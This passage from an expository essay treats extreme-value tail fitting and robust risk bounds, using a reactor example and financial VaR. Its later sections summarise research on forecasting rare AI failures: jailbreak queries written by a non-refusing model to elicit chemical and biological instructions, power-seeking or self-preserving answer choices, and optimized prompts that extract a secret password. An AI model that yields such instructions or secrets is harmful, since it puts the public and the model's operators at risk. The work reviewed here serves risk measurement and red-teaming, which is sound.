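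The r in the formula is the rate in the tests, which can differ greatly from the rate under the plan that the search returns. In one of Aguilar Martín's games, a tiebreak rule decided about 2.5% of random games but roughly half of the games between competent players. A similar gap would arise at the plant if the owners tested typical schedules and then ran the hottest one. The gap would be wider still if the reinforced test vessel had a different relief valve that could not jam, because r would then be zero in the tests and no number of runs would reveal the danger.

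### A thousand schedules

The following example is more favorable to the owners, because they test every candidate directly and the tests are faithful to the real vessel. Each of 1,000 schedules has a fitted harm probability of one in a million, which just meets the limit. Each schedule gets its own 10,000 test runs, for a total of ten million, a thousand times as many as the owners can actually run.

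For 990 of the schedules the fitted tail is exactly right. The ten with the highest reward run so hot that the relief valve can jam, which happens in 3 runs per 100,000 and always bursts the vessel. Their true harm probability is therefore 31 in a million, made up of 1 from the ordinary tail and 30 from the valve. A schedule passes its tests if the valve never jams in them. (If an ordinary burst also disqualified a schedule, about one schedule in a hundred would drop out for that reason, and the results would barely change.)

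The probability that a jam-prone schedule passes is

(1 − 0.00003)^10,000 ≈ e^(−0.3) ≈ 0.74

So each of the ten has a 26% chance of being caught. The chance of catching all ten is 0.26^10, or about 1.4 in a million. At least one will almost certainly pass, and since these ten have the highest rewards, the search will return one of them.

On average, 7.4 jam-prone schedules pass, along with the 990 safe ones. The average true harm probability among the passing schedules, in millionths, is about

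(990 × 1 + 7.4 × 31) / 997.4 ≈ 1.2

The fitted tail is thus only about 20% too low for a typical passing schedule, but too low by a factor of 31 for the selected plan.

An audit of randomly chosen schedules would usually miss this. Even if inspectors could learn the exact harm probability of each of 50 passing schedules drawn at random, about two times in three they would find nothing wrong. They would then conclude, correctly, that the fitted tail is accurate for nearly all schedules.

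More tests on every schedule do solve the problem eventually, because here the test vessel can jam too.

| Runs per schedule | A given jam-prone schedule passes | At least one of the ten passes | Expected true harm of the selected plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 74% | over 99.99% | 31 in a million |
| 30,000 | 41% | 99.5% | 31 in a million |
| 100,000 | 5% | 40% | 13 in a million |
| 300,000 | 0.01% | 0.1% | 1 in a million |

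At 30,000 runs, the tests catch most of the dangerous schedules, but the selected plan is hardly any safer because the search can still select a dangerous schedule if even one passes. At 100,000 runs, by the rule of three, the tests would have a 95% chance of revealing the jam in any one schedule that has it, but there is still a 40% chance that at least one of the ten dangerous schedules passes.

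The owners' real budget is ten thousand runs, enough for ten runs per schedule. The jam-prone schedules would then get a hundred runs between them, and the chance of seeing even one jam in those runs would be 0.3%.

The search can select a plan that exceeds the harm limit even if the most productive schedules are not all jam-prone. Suppose each of them has an even chance of being jam-prone. Testing rejects some of the jam-prone ones, so the best schedule that passes is jam-prone with probability 0.37/(0.37 + 0.50), or 43%. The selected plan's expected harm probability is then about 14 in a million, still far over the limit.

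### Heavier tails behind the same readings

A search can also do damage without a separate failure mode, if schedules that look alike in the tests have tails of different shape. Three schedules might each exceed 14 bar in one run in 100, with the same scale of 0.65 bar but true shape parameters of −0.1, 0 and +0.1. An owner who fits an exponential tail to each would estimate a harm probability of one in a million for all three, while the true values are practically zero, 1 in a million and 15 in a million. One hundred readings above the cut-off are hardly enough to tell the three apart.

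Suppose the schedule that uses up its cooling reserve has the heaviest tail. Ordinary batches look the same as before, but a batch that starts to overheat now gets hotter than it would have. This schedule is also the fastest, so the search returns it, even though its probability of harm is 15 times the limit.

Selection causes only part of the harm in this case. The average harm probability of the three schedules is already about 5 in a million, because a shape that is 0.1 too heavy adds far more harm than a shape that is 0.1 too light removes. Choosing by reward then triples that average. In the thousand-schedule example, the average was nearly right and selection caused almost all of the harm.

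The owners could estimate the tail shape separately for each schedule, which would replace some of the structured error with noise, but the noise is large. Among 1,000 schedules whose true shape is zero, the lowest estimate would typically be about −0.3. At that value the fitted tail ends well below 20 bar, so the schedule appears to have no chance of bursting the vessel.

*Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) illustrates how large a curvature error can get once a computer has optimized the behaviour. For control policies trained on one simulated task, a normal curve with the observed mean and spread understated the violation rate by a factor of two million. The training had used a bound that holds for any distribution, so it had not exploited the normal curve's error. A search that relied on the normal curve could have exploited it.

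These mechanisms are instances of Goodhart's law, which says that a statistical regularity tends to break down once people use it to guide decisions. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four kinds of breakdown, including the *regressional* and the *extremal*. In the regressional kind, selecting for an imperfect measure also selects for its noise, as in the optimizer's curse. In the extremal kind, selection leads to options in a region where the old relationship between measure and goal no longer holds.

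Extremal Goodhart has two forms, which match the two kinds of structured error at the plant. In *model insufficiency*, as with the curvature error, the relationship is the same everywhere but the model of it is too simple. Manheim and Garrabrant's example is a low-degree polynomial that fits well in the observed range, where the higher-order terms are small, until selection moves to where they are large. In a *change in regime*, as with the jammed valve, a different process takes over beyond some boundary. Another example is a gauge that reads too low in winds stronger than it was built for.

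*Embedded Agency* (2019) compares the difference between regressional and extremal Goodhart to that between interpolation and extrapolation. It describes regressional Goodhart as the easiest kind to overcome, since Bayesian methods deal with it. Extremal Goodhart is harder to anticipate, because behaviour can change sharply with little or no warning.

The search can produce this harm without any intent to deceive. Manheim and Garrabrant put cases involving a second agent with its own goals in a separate *adversarial* category, while their regressional and extremal kinds of Goodhart effect require only selection. In the thousand-schedule example, a clerk with a spreadsheet could delete the schedules that failed, sort the rest by product per day, and arrive at the same jam-prone schedule.

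### Minimizing the wrong Value-at-Risk

A planner can run into the same problem without seeking reward, just by minimizing the risk figure. Financial regulation provides an example. Banks and insurers often measure risk by *Value-at-Risk* (VaR), the loss they have only a small, specified probability of exceeding over a given period. The European Union's Solvency II rules, for instance, set an insurer's capital requirement at the loss it would exceed in one year out of 200.

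Lévy Véhel (2018), in *A simple isochore model evidencing regulation risk*, models a firm that assumes prices move continuously, when in fact they can drop in large jumps. The firm tries to minimize its value at risk (VaR) while keeping up a minimum volume of activity. Lévy Véhel concludes that this will in effect maximize the firm's true VaR.

An invented example shows how this can happen. An insurer can choose among three portfolios that support the same volume of business and break even in a normal year. The steadier ones carry a 1% chance per year of a sudden large loss. The insurer models only everyday variation and assumes it is normally distributed. All amounts are in millions of euros.

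| Portfolio | Everyday standard deviation | Sudden loss | VaR in the model | True VaR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | none | 25.8 | 25.8 |
| B | 8 | 40 | 20.6 | 40 |
| C | 6 | 60 | 15.5 | 60 |

The model's figure is 2.58 standard deviations, the level that a normal distribution exceeds once in 200 years. The true figure for C is 60. The sudden loss occurs in one year out of 100, and everyday losses push the total above 60 in half of those years, while everyday gains keep it below 60 in the other half. The insurer therefore loses more than 60 in one year out of 200. The model ranks the portfolios in the reverse of their true order, so an insurer that minimizes modelled VaR picks the most dangerous one.

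Because the insurer must maintain a minimum volume of activity, it cannot reduce risk harmlessly by doing less business, which would lower both figures. It can lower the modelled VaR only by changing the risk into a form that the model does not capture. Ten years of records would probably not help, since there is a 90% chance that they contain no sudden loss.

Lévy Véhel calls the analysis "much stylised", and it shows only that the effect is possible in markets. The same is true of the table, whose result depends on the figures chosen. If the sudden loss in C had a chance of 0.4% per year instead of 1%, even the correct one-in-200 VaR would be only about 18.5, because VaR does not depend on the size of losses beyond its cut-off. In a later paper, *Regulation Risk*, Le Courtois, Lévy-Véhel and Walter (2020) describe a swap of volatility risk for jump risk under the rules that followed recent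 financial crises. They present this as something many practitioners feel is happening.

Optimizing a flawed risk measure doesn't always backfire like this. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, proved that the outcome depends critically on the tail of the discrepancy between the measure and the goal. They model the measure M as the true goal G plus a discrepancy ξ, and optimization as keeping only cases where M exceeds a rising threshold m. Their proof assumes that the discrepancy is independent of the goal. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop that assumption and work out two cases.

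If G and ξ are jointly normal, with variances a and b and covariance c, and G varies more than ξ, then for large m the average goal grows in proportion to the measure:

E[G | M > m] ≈ m × (a + c)/(a + b + 2c)

With a = 4, b = 1 and c = 0, four fifths of the measured improvement is real. Majka and El-Mhamdi call this case *benign*. As scores rise, the correlation between measure and goal falls to zero, but the goal keeps growing.

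In the other case, the goal has an exponential tail, the discrepancy has a power-law tail, and large discrepancies tend to occur where the goal is small. The average goal then falls towards zero, its minimum, as m rises, because an extreme score almost always comes from an extreme discrepancy, and extreme discrepancies come with poor outcomes. If "goal" means true safety, the insurer's situation is of this second type, since the portfolios that look safest in the model do so because it leaves out jumps.

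### When the search does no harm

The selected plan is worse than a random passing plan only if, among the plans that pass, true harm rises with reward. If the ten jam-prone schedules were scattered at random among the thousand, the search would have only about a 0.7% chance of returning one, and the selected plan's expected harm probability would be 1.2 in a million, the same as the average. If they were the ten least productive, the search would never return one. This could happen if, for example, poor mixing both slowed the reaction and caused the overheating.

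Even if estimation errors are unrelated to reward, the search can select a plan far over the risk limit when true risk rises with reward, as it usually does in a chemical plant. In the calculation with estimates off by a factor of three, the errors were independent of everything else, and the selected plan still ended up 12 times over the limit. Schedules with higher rewards were also riskier, and some of them passed the limit because their risk was underestimated.

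A search cannot exploit an error that is the same for every plan. Smith and Winkler show this with two equally good options whose estimates are each equally likely to be too high or too low. If the errors are independent, the estimate for the better-looking option is too high 75% of the time. If the errors always match, it is too high only 50% of the time, so picking the better-looking option introduces no bias. A fitted tail that understated every schedule's harm probability by the same factor would be just as dangerous for a schedule chosen at random as for one chosen by search, so the owners would need to correct it even if they did no searching.

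When the most productive schedule already meets the harm limit, its margin below the limit protects against some errors. Suppose the limit is one in a million and the schedule's fitted harm probability is one in a billion. The curve could understate the probability by a factor of 100 and the schedule would still meet the limit. But a hidden failure mode adds to the harm probability instead of multiplying it. A valve jam that causes harm in 3 runs per 100,000 puts the schedule at 30 times the limit, however low the fitted probability was.

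A search over fewer candidates is less likely to come across a bad case. If the owners had drawn ten of the thousand schedules at random and searched only those, the chance of choosing a jam-prone one would have been about 7%, and the expected harm probability about 3 in a million. The risk depends on how many different errors the search can choose between, so a thousand schedules that differ only in their start time are effectively one candidate.

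Finally, the fit may overstate harm. A straight line through the ten highest scores overstates it on average when the tail is exactly exponential, and the plant then loses some production instead of a vessel. This protects the owners only if the fit overstates the harm of the plan that the search returns. If the fit is too cautious for 990 schedules but too lenient for the ten most productive, it will look conservative on average, and the search will still return one of those ten.

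## The case for extrapolating and testing the fit

The reactor's owners have to assume something about pressures above 17 bar. Running a schedule because none of its tests ended in a burst amounts to assuming zero risk, while under the rule of three they would have to reject every schedule. A fitted tail gives them a figure between these extremes. It rests on an assumption, but they can write that assumption down, compare it with next year's pressures and correct it.

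Developers of language models need such a figure even more, because deployment involves far more queries than any test. Jones and colleagues object that searching for failures directly instead, by optimizing prompts until the model misbehaves, finds some failures too rare ever to occur in practice and misses others when the optimizer searches the wrong prompts. They also suggest that developers continue the forecast after release by tracking the highest elicitation probability among real queries, refitting the line as more queries arrive, and estimating how much longer the model can run at low risk.

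### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues tested two Claude models and their base models on queries about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. For each substance, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet trained to help without refusing wrote 100,000 queries meant to draw out instructions. The researchers then computed how likely each query was to make the tested model produce one particular harmful sentence.

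They then split the queries into test sets of 100 to 1,000 and separate deployment sets of 10,000 to 90,000. They fitted the Gumbel-tail line to the ten highest test scores and forecast the highest elicitation probability in the deployment set. For comparison, they also fitted a normal curve to all the transformed test scores and called this the log-normal method. The table gives average errors in powers of ten, with the equivalent factor in brackets.

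| Forecast quantity | Gumbel-tail error | Log-normal error |
|---|---|---|
| Elicitation probability of the riskiest query | 1.7 (about 50-fold) | 2.4 (about 240-fold) |
| Share of queries above a danger threshold | 0.8 (6-fold) | 3.7 (4,500-fold) |
| Chance of at least one harmful answer in deployment | 1.3 (19-fold) | 2.5 (330-fold) |

For the riskiest query, the Gumbel-tail forecast was too low in 34% of cases and the log-normal forecast in 72%. Most of the probabilities were tiny, so the average absolute error was below 0.02 for both methods.

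The forecast errors vary widely around the average of 1.7 powers of ten. Jones and colleagues report that 72% of the Gumbel-tail forecasts came within a factor of ten. For the overall average to be 1.7, the other 28% must have missed by at least 3.4 powers of ten on average, a factor of about 2,500. Increasing the test set from 100 to 1,000 queries cut the average Gumbel-tail error from 2.0 to 1.3 powers of ten, while the log-normal error hardly changed. With 900 test queries and 90,000 in deployment, 86% of the Gumbel-tail forecasts came within a factor of ten.

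The second row of the table is the closest to the reactor problem. Here the researchers forecast what share of queries would produce a key word with a probability above some threshold, such as 50%, but only where that share was below one query per test set. When they averaged the forecasts from many random test sets, the Gumbel-tail error halved to 0.38, while the log-normal error fell only from 3.7 to 3.5. Averaging removes most of the sampling noise, so the remaining error is mainly structured. It is a factor of 2.4 for the Gumbel-tail fit and nearly 3,000 for the log-normal fit. The log-normal error even grew with the size of the test set, from 3.3 to 4.0, though the larger sets were also used for rarer behaviour.

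Another experiment shows that refusing to extrapolate makes a developer's risk estimates less accurate. The researchers sampled up to 500 answers per query from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for the key word anywhere in the text. They used these results to forecast how risky the riskiest query among up to 10,000 would be. The forecasts were off by a factor of 1.5 on average, compared with a factor of 3 for assuming that deployment would be no worse than the worst test query. The error from not extrapolating rose to a factor of 5.4 in the cases that matter most, where no test query produced the key word more than half the time but some deployment query did. In these cases, the forecasts were off by a factor of 1.4 and gave a correct warning 75% of the time.

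The method's advantage was smaller for a different kind of behaviour, choosing power-seeking or self-preserving answers to multiple-choice questions. Jones and colleagues wrote roughly 100,000 system prompts, the standing instructions that turn a model into, say, a medical or sales assistant, and forecast how likely the worst one was to make Claude 3.5 Sonnet choose such an answer. The method's average absolute error was 0.05, compared with 0.12 for the log-normal method. Where no test prompt had made the bad answer more likely than not, the errors were 0.14 and 0.18 respectively.

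### Choosing between two attackers

One experiment used the forecasts to guide a decision. Red-teamers, who attack a model to find its weaknesses, often have another model write their queries. Jones and colleagues imagined a red-teamer with a fixed budget who can use either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or Claude 3.5 Haiku. If Sonnet costs ten times as much, the choice is between 50,000 Haiku queries and 5,000 Sonnet queries. The red-teamer sees 100 to 1,000 queries from each model and forecasts which option will produce the single most dangerous query.

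Across 223 settings, the forecast picked the better option 63% of the time. Always picking the more frequent winner would have been right 54% of the time. Many of the wrong choices made little difference because the two options were about equally good. When the true results differed by more than a factor of 100, the forecast was right 79% of the time, so about one in five of those choices was still a large mistake.

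Here too the forecasts tended to overshoot, and more so over longer extrapolations. Haiku always gets the longer extrapolation because the budget buys more Haiku queries, so the bias favours Haiku. The error therefore depends on the option, even with only two to choose from.

### Training a model to fit the forecast

A developer whose forecast is poor can change the model instead of the curve. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training ML Models with Predictable Failures*, turn the forecast error into a training target:

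loss = Σ wⱼ × (forecast of the j-th highest deployment score − actual j-th highest score)²

The weights wⱼ make each tenfold increase in deployment size count equally. Since the scores depend on the model's parameters, ordinary training can reduce this loss. But training can also reduce it by making the model riskier, so Schwarzer and Niekum discard the part of each update that would raise a task's risk score. They also add a penalty to keep the model close to its original behaviour or original goal.

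The researchers tried this in two small settings, each with a rare failure mode that a test set would usually miss. In the *password game*, the language model Qwen3-0.6B had to keep a one-word password secret. About 0.3% of the prompts were attacks that a computer had optimized to extract the password. A test set of 44 prompts usually contained none of these attacks, while the 891 deployment prompts contained about three. The researchers trained on 33 passwords and measured the forecast on seven new ones. In the *gridworld*, a program had to cross an 8-by-8 grid to a goal, and about one layout in 650 was full of traps. The score was how far the program fell short of the best possible result.

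The table shows the factor by which a linear correction to the worst-case forecast, learned from the training examples, reduced its squared error.

| Method | Password game | Gridworld |
|---|---|---|
| Correction alone | under 20 | 6 |
| Training to reduce risk directly | under 20 | 15 |
| The same, with correction | under 20 | 26 |
| Training on forecast error | about 60 | 14 |
| The same, with correction | about 75 | 52 |

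In the password game, training reduced the typical forecast error from a factor of about 57 to a factor of 1.8. Training on forecast error and training directly on risk both made the worst leak about 40 orders of magnitude less likely, but training on forecast error changed the model's behaviour on ordinary conversations far less. In the gridworld, training on forecast error was no better than training directly on risk until the researchers added the correction.

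With the larger Qwen3-8B, the squared error shrank only 1.4-fold over three runs, and the correction alone barely reduced it. Schwarzer and Niekum attribute the smaller gain mainly to a better starting forecast, which left less to improve, though the error after training was also larger than in the small model.

In both settings, the training examples included the rare failure mode. They covered the same kinds of attack as the tests, though the seven passwords were new. A developer who already knows of a rare failure could use this method to make forecasts account for it. The reactor's owners could similarly redesign the relief valve so that it sticks slightly, and often, before it ever jams, but only if they already knew that it can jam.

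### Extrapolating the plan instead of the probability

Deo and Murthy avoid estimating a tiny probability for each plan. They first find the cheapest plan that meets a moderate limit, such as a 20% violation rate, at which counting works well. Then they enlarge the whole plan by a common factor. If x₀ is the plan for the moderate limit, the stricter plans are

x(t) = tʳ × x₀, for t ≥ 1

The constant r depends on the problem. In the transport problem, r is 1, so all factory capacities and shipments grow in the same proportion.

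Extrapolation works if the problem scales. For some fixed r, a plan tʳ times as large must cope with disturbances t times as large, at least approximately once both are large, and cost must rise in proportion to the plan's size. The disturbances also need a regular joint tail. Either their probability density falls as a power of distance, as in a Pareto distribution, or the negative logarithm of the density grows as a power of distance, as in a normal distribution. Deo and Murthy prove that under these conditions, as the limit on the probability of harm tightens, the best plans approach fixed proportions and only their size keeps growing. The planner can therefore learn the proportions at a looser limit, where data are plentiful.

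They tested the method on the transport problem with 30 distribution centres and 1,000 samples of demand. "Counting" in the table means optimizing directly for a target of 1 in 100,000.

| Demand | Plan | True violation rate | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light-tailed | counting | 3% | 153 |
| Light-tailed | moderate plan × 1.5 | 2% | 151 |
| Light-tailed | moderate plan × 2.9 | 1 in 100,000 | 292 |
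| Heavy-tailed | counting | 0.4% | 791 |
| Heavy-tailed | moderate plan × 12.6 | 0.1% | 557 |
| Heavy-tailed | moderate plan × 34.2 | 9 in 100,000 | 1,511 |

With heavy tails, the scaled plan had a quarter as many violations and cost 30% less. Deo and Murthy also prove that, as the sample grows, no clearly cheaper plan can be clearly safer than the scaled plan, even at violation rates far below 1/N. Because the theorem compares logarithms of probabilities, the scaled plan could still be several times riskier than the best plan at the same cost.

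The method also gives the optimizer little to exploit. The optimizer compares many plans only at the moderate limit, where a sample of 1,000 contains about 200 violations. There is some optimism even there, since the light-tailed plan aimed at 20% but violated the constraint 27% of the time. Beyond that level only one number changes, so the optimizer never picks the lowest of a thousand far-tail estimates. But any hidden failure mode in the moderate plan, such as a valve that can jam, remains in the enlarged plan even if it has twice the cooling capacity.

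A planner who uses this method still doesn't know the violation rate. Deo and Murthy could fill in the third column because they had chosen the demand distribution themselves. Since even their tail assumptions are too weak to guarantee that a plan meets a limit far below 1/N, they recommend fixing the budget and minimizing the risk instead. That suits a power company deciding how much to spend on reliability, but the reactor's owners have to meet a fixed limit.

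Choi, Deo and colleagues (2026), in *Decision-Scaled Scenario Approach for Rare Chance-Constrained Optimization*, go back to the fixed limit. They start from the *scenario approach*, which looks for the best plan that is safe in every one of N sampled scenarios. For convex problems, the plan meets the harm limit α with confidence 1 − β if

N ≥ (2/α) × (ln(1/β) + d)

where d is the number of quantities to decide. With one such quantity and 99% confidence, a limit of 1 in 1,000 takes 11,211 scenarios. This holds for any distribution.

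Choi and colleagues add a safety margin s. If larger plans are safer, the planner shrinks the plan by a factor that depends on s, and the smaller plan must still survive every scenario. In return, the α in the formula becomes α^(1/s^q), where q describes how fast the tail falls (1 for an exponential tail, 2 for a normal one). With a normal tail, a margin of 1.2 reduces the number of scenarios from 11,211 to 1,359. At the reactor's limit of one in a million, the same margin reduces it from 11.2 million to about 165,000. A margin of 1.43 would bring it below the owners' ten thousand.

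The less demanding method has a weaker guarantee, which holds only in the limit as α goes to zero. For any positive δ, the true violation rate stays below α^(1−δ) once α is small enough, but the theorem gives no threshold for α. With α at one in a million and δ at 0.1, the bound would still allow a rate of about four in a million. The method also needs a tail whose log-density falls at a power rate, which rules out power-law tails (those with a positive shape parameter).

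In tests on a portfolio of 20 assets and on the design of a load-bearing column, the typical violation rate stayed below limits of 1 in 1,000, 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000. The plans cost slightly more than those from the ordinary scenario approach. Choi and colleagues knew the correct q in each test, but the owners would have to estimate it from their high readings, so they could still get the tail's shape wrong.

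### Four checks on a fitted tail

The owners have several ways to test a fitted tail before relying on it.

| Check | What the owners do | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold stability | refit the curve at higher cut-offs and compare the shape estimates | a cut-off so low that ordinary runs distort the fit |
| Quantile plot | plot each high reading against the pressure the curve predicts for its rank | a clear bend, or a reading far off the line |
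| Held-out extremes | fit the curve without the highest readings, then predict them | a bend near the edge of the data |
| Backtest | fit to a small batch of runs, then forecast the worst of a much larger batch | the usual size and direction of the error over a long extrapolation |

These checks catch large errors but are unlikely to detect an error of 0.1 in the shape, which was enough to make harm 15 times more likely. In the threshold-stability check, for example, raising the cut-off from 14 to 15 bar leaves the owners only about 21 readings and roughly doubles the standard error of the shape, to 0.22. The estimates at different cut-offs also share much of their data, so a flat plot is weaker evidence of a good fit than it appears.

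A quantile plot shows more of the tail at once. Jones and colleagues drew such plots for their sampled jailbreak probabilities, and many of the tails, though not all, were roughly straight. But the last few points, which are nearest the extrapolation region, scatter widely even when the curve is right.

Holding out the extremes is a stricter test because it checks the curve against readings that were not used to fit it. Suppose the owners fit an exponential tail to the lower excesses and get the scale of 0.65 bar exactly right. The curve then predicts about 2.1 runs above 16.5 bar. If the true tail has a shape of +0.1 and the same starting scale, the expected number is 3.9. If the owners reject the curve when they see five or more such runs, they would reject a correct curve 7% of the time and catch the heavier tail only 34% of the time.

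Jones and colleagues got their accuracy figures by backtesting, which is the only one of these checks that tests a long extrapolation directly. The owners could fit the curve to 100 runs and forecast the highest pressure in the other 9,900. In relative terms, this is about as long a step as going from ten thousand runs to a million. They could repeat this with other batches to estimate the average error and correct for it.

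The backtest, however, covers probabilities from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 10,000, while the owners need those from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in a million. Jones and colleagues had the same limitation. Their deployment sets were small enough to have served as test sets, and they expect the method to carry over to billions of queries because this needs only slightly more extrapolation on a logarithmic plot. Anthropic's summary of their work compares the method to measuring a lake's temperature at a few shallow depths and predicting how cold it is further down. In summer, the temperature in many lakes drops abruptly some metres down. Readings from the warm water above would fit a smooth curve and pass a backtest, but the curve would not predict the drop.

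A jam in the relief valve is the reactor's version of that layer. In the thousand-schedule example, the tests of a jam-prone schedule miss the jam 74% of the time. All four checks use the same readings, so they miss it too. In the other 26% of cases, the vessel bursts during testing, so the owners learn of the problem without the checks.

### Forecasts that nobody had selected

Another problem with using the accuracy figures from Jones and colleagues to justify a plan search is that they drew the test and deployment queries at random from the same pool, and never selected a set of queries for its low forecast. A planner comes close to doing that when it discards every schedule with a high forecast and takes the most productive of the rest. Jones and colleagues also leave out changes in the queries between testing and deployment, such as those caused by attackers who adapt to the model.

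Repeating the earlier calculation of a search over noisy estimates with forecast errors of the measured size shows how much selection can matter. The best figure in the table of forecast errors, an average error of 0.8 powers of ten, corresponds to a standard deviation of about one power of ten if the errors are normal. If the errors are also independent from one schedule to the next, a search over ten schedules typically returns one about 1.8 times over the limit, and a search over a thousand returns one nearly 80 times over. Even if averaging had removed the noise, the remaining error of 0.38 is about as large as the one that earlier put the selected plan 12 times over the limit.

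Someone who favours extrapolation can fairly reply that any other analysis of the same runs would also miss the jam. The forecast can still rule schedules out. If the ordinary tail alone puts a schedule at 50 times the limit, the owners have good reason to reject it, and if the forecast was too high, they lose only some production. A forecast below the limit is weaker evidence that a schedule is safe, because the search tends to select schedules whose risk the curve understates.

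## The case for assuming the worst tail the data allow

The owners could judge each plan x by its worst-case tail bound B(x), the highest harm probability consistent with the data and a stated assumption, instead of by the best-fitting tail. If the true tail of every candidate satisfies that assumption, then p(x) ≤ B(x) for every plan, and any plan with B(x) ≤ α meets the harm limit. This holds however the search found the plan and however many others it rejected. Operations researchers call this approach distributionally robust optimization.

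With finite data, the bound holds only with some confidence, and that confidence has to cover all the candidates jointly. If the owners compute a separate 95% bound for each of 1,000 schedules, around 50 of them may be too low, and the search can pick one of those schedules. Raising the confidence of each bound to 99.995% reduces to 5% the chance that any bound is too low, but makes every bound looser.

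### Convex tails

*Tail Analysis without Parametric Models* (Lam and Mottet, 2015) assumes that beyond the cut-off, the density (the curve whose area gives the probability) is convex, meaning that it falls more and more gently. All the common tail formulas satisfy this assumption. The method estimates three numbers from the data: the probability β of exceeding the cut-off, the density η at the cut-off, and the steepness ν with which the density is falling there. The worst case is the convex curve consistent with these numbers that puts the most probability above the threshold. One of the paper's examples is the pricing of reinsurance for Danish fires, where only seven of 2,156 recorded losses reached the level at which the contract starts to pay.

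Bai, Lam and Zhang (2023), in *A Distributionally Robust Optimization Framework for Extreme Event Estimation*, give the answer as a formula. Draw a straight line that starts at height η at the cut-off and falls with steepness ν. It reaches zero at a distance of η/ν. A convex density cannot pass below this line, so the triangle under the line, with area η²/(2ν), is probability that has to stay near the cut-off. All the rest may lie as far out as one likes. If the line reaches zero before the threshold, then

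worst case = β − η²/(2ν)

For the reactor, β is 0.01. Under the exponential fit with a scale of 0.65 bar, η is 0.01/0.65 and ν is 0.01/0.65². The line reaches zero at 14.65 bar, and the triangle under it has an area of 0.005. The other 0.005 of probability may lie above 20 bar, so the worst-case harm probability is 5 in 1,000, which is 5,000 times the fitted probability of one in a million.

Bai and colleagues show that the bound is less wasteful when the true tail is heavy. Their formula gives these figures for tails that start with the same scale.

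| True shape parameter | True harm probability | Worst convex tail | Overstatement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 5.0 in 1,000 | 5,000 times |
| +0.1 | 1.5 in 100,000 | 5.5 in 1,000 | 370 times |
| +0.2 | 5.4 in 100,000 | 5.8 in 1,000 | 110 times |

The third column hardly changes, although the true harm probability rises 54-fold. A planner using this bound would mostly rank schedules by how often they exceed 14 bar.

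The tail behind the bound is also physically absurd, because the density has to extend to pressures of around 1,000 bar to come within 1% of the bound. If the owners can show that no run could exceed 25 bar, the worst case falls to about 1.2 in 1,000, which is still more than a thousand times the limit.

With no assumption about the tail's shape, the harm probability can't exceed 1 in 100, because every run above 20 bar is also above 14. Convexity halves that limit. The rule of three gives a tighter bound from the same data, since ten thousand runs without a burst put the upper bound at 3 in 10,000. Bai and colleagues allow extra constraints, such as how often runs fall in a given range, so the owners could add their clean record to the calculation, but the record would then account for nearly all of the reduction in the bound. Moving the cut-off doesn't help either. For an exponential tail,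 the bound is always half the probability of exceeding the cut-off. A bound of one in a million therefore needs a cut-off that two runs in a million exceed, and it would take ten million runs to collect 20 readings above it. By the rule of three, three million runs without a burst would give the same bound.

If the three numbers and any extra constraints hold with 95% confidence, and the true density is convex, the method guarantees that its bound holds with at least 95% confidence, because the true tail is one of the curves in the comparison. In numerical tests by Bai and colleagues, such bounds held more often than the confidence bounds of ordinary extreme value theory, but were looser. Lam and Mottet concede that their bound can be too pessimistic and recommend it mainly for small samples.

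A hidden failure mode breaks the convexity assumption. Lam and Mottet point out that convexity excludes "surprising" bumps in the density, and a valve that jams and sends the pressure to 24 bar produces such a bump. In the thousand-schedule example the bound would still hold, but only because it is so loose. It is 5 in 1,000, while the jam-prone schedules have a harm probability of 31 in a million. To lower the bound to near one in a million, the owners would need an assumption that rules out almost every bump, including real ones.

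### Sets built around a fitted tail

A second family of methods keeps the fitted tail as a centre and considers every distribution within some distance δ of it. The collection is called an *ambiguity set*, and δ is its radius. Many of the distances in use are *f-divergences*, which compare two distributions P and Q by averaging a function f of the ratio between their densities. For a single event such as a burst, the worst case has a simple form. If the fitted tail gives harm a probability p, the set allows any probability q that satisfies

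p × f(q/p) + (1 − p) × f((1 − q)/(1 − p)) ≤ δ

The most popular choice is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, with f(r) = r ln r. If the true distribution Q is at divergence δ from P, a typical sample of n runs is e^(nδ) times as likely under Q as under P. At a radius of 0.0001, this factor is only 2.7 after ten thousand runs, so the owners could hardly tell the two distributions apart. Yet if the fitted harm probability is one in a million, a set of this radius includes a harm probability of 38 in a million. A radius of 0.01 allows 1.6 in 1,000, and 0.1 allows 1.2 in 100.

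The distance also determines the shape of the worst tail. Blanchet and Murthy proved that a KL set, however small its radius, contains a tail that falls no faster than a constant divided by the square of the logarithm of the fitted probability. For an exponential fit, that logarithm is proportional to the pressure, so the set includes a tail that falls like 1/x², which has a shape parameter of 0.5. For a power-law fit, the worst tail falls more slowly than any power law. They also studied Rényi divergences, in which a setting a > 1 controls how heavily large ratios count. If the worst-case tail has a limiting shape, it is the fitted shape multiplied by a/(a − 1). With a = 2, for example, a fitted shape of 0.1 becomes 0.2.

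*Wasserstein distance* instead measures how far probability has to move, on average, to turn one distribution into the other. With a radius of 0.01 bar, an adversary could take all the runs that the exponential fit places between about 15 and 20 bar and push them over the threshold, which raises the harm probability to 2.3 in 1,000. If moving a unit of probability out to a level x counts as about xˢ, and the total is limited to δ, the adversary can put a share δ/xˢ of the runs there, whatever the fitted tail was. Birghila, Aigner and Engelke (2021) proved in *Distributionally robust tail bounds based on Wasserstein distance and f-divergence* that the worst tail does fall like δ/xˢ, provided that the fitted tail is lighter than that. The modeller's choice of s therefore determines the worst tail's shape, and the high pressure readings no longer influence it. Sets based on f-divergences remain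 more sensitive to the fit.

### What the caution costs

A planner that has to satisfy the worst case needs a larger safety margin, and Deo and Murthy worked out how fast the cost of that margin grows as the harm limit tightens. Suppose the reactor's owners keep the schedule but can buy a stronger vessel, and they use a radius of 0.1 around the exponential fit. The table shows the burst pressure they would need to bring the worst-case harm probability down to one in a million.

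| Distance | f(r) | Fitted harm probability needed | Burst pressure needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (trust the fit) | – | 1 in a million | 20 bar |
| Exponentially growing | (r − 1)² × eʳ | 1 in 10 million | 21.5 bar |
| Chi-squared | (r − 1)²/2 | 5 in a trillion | 28 bar |
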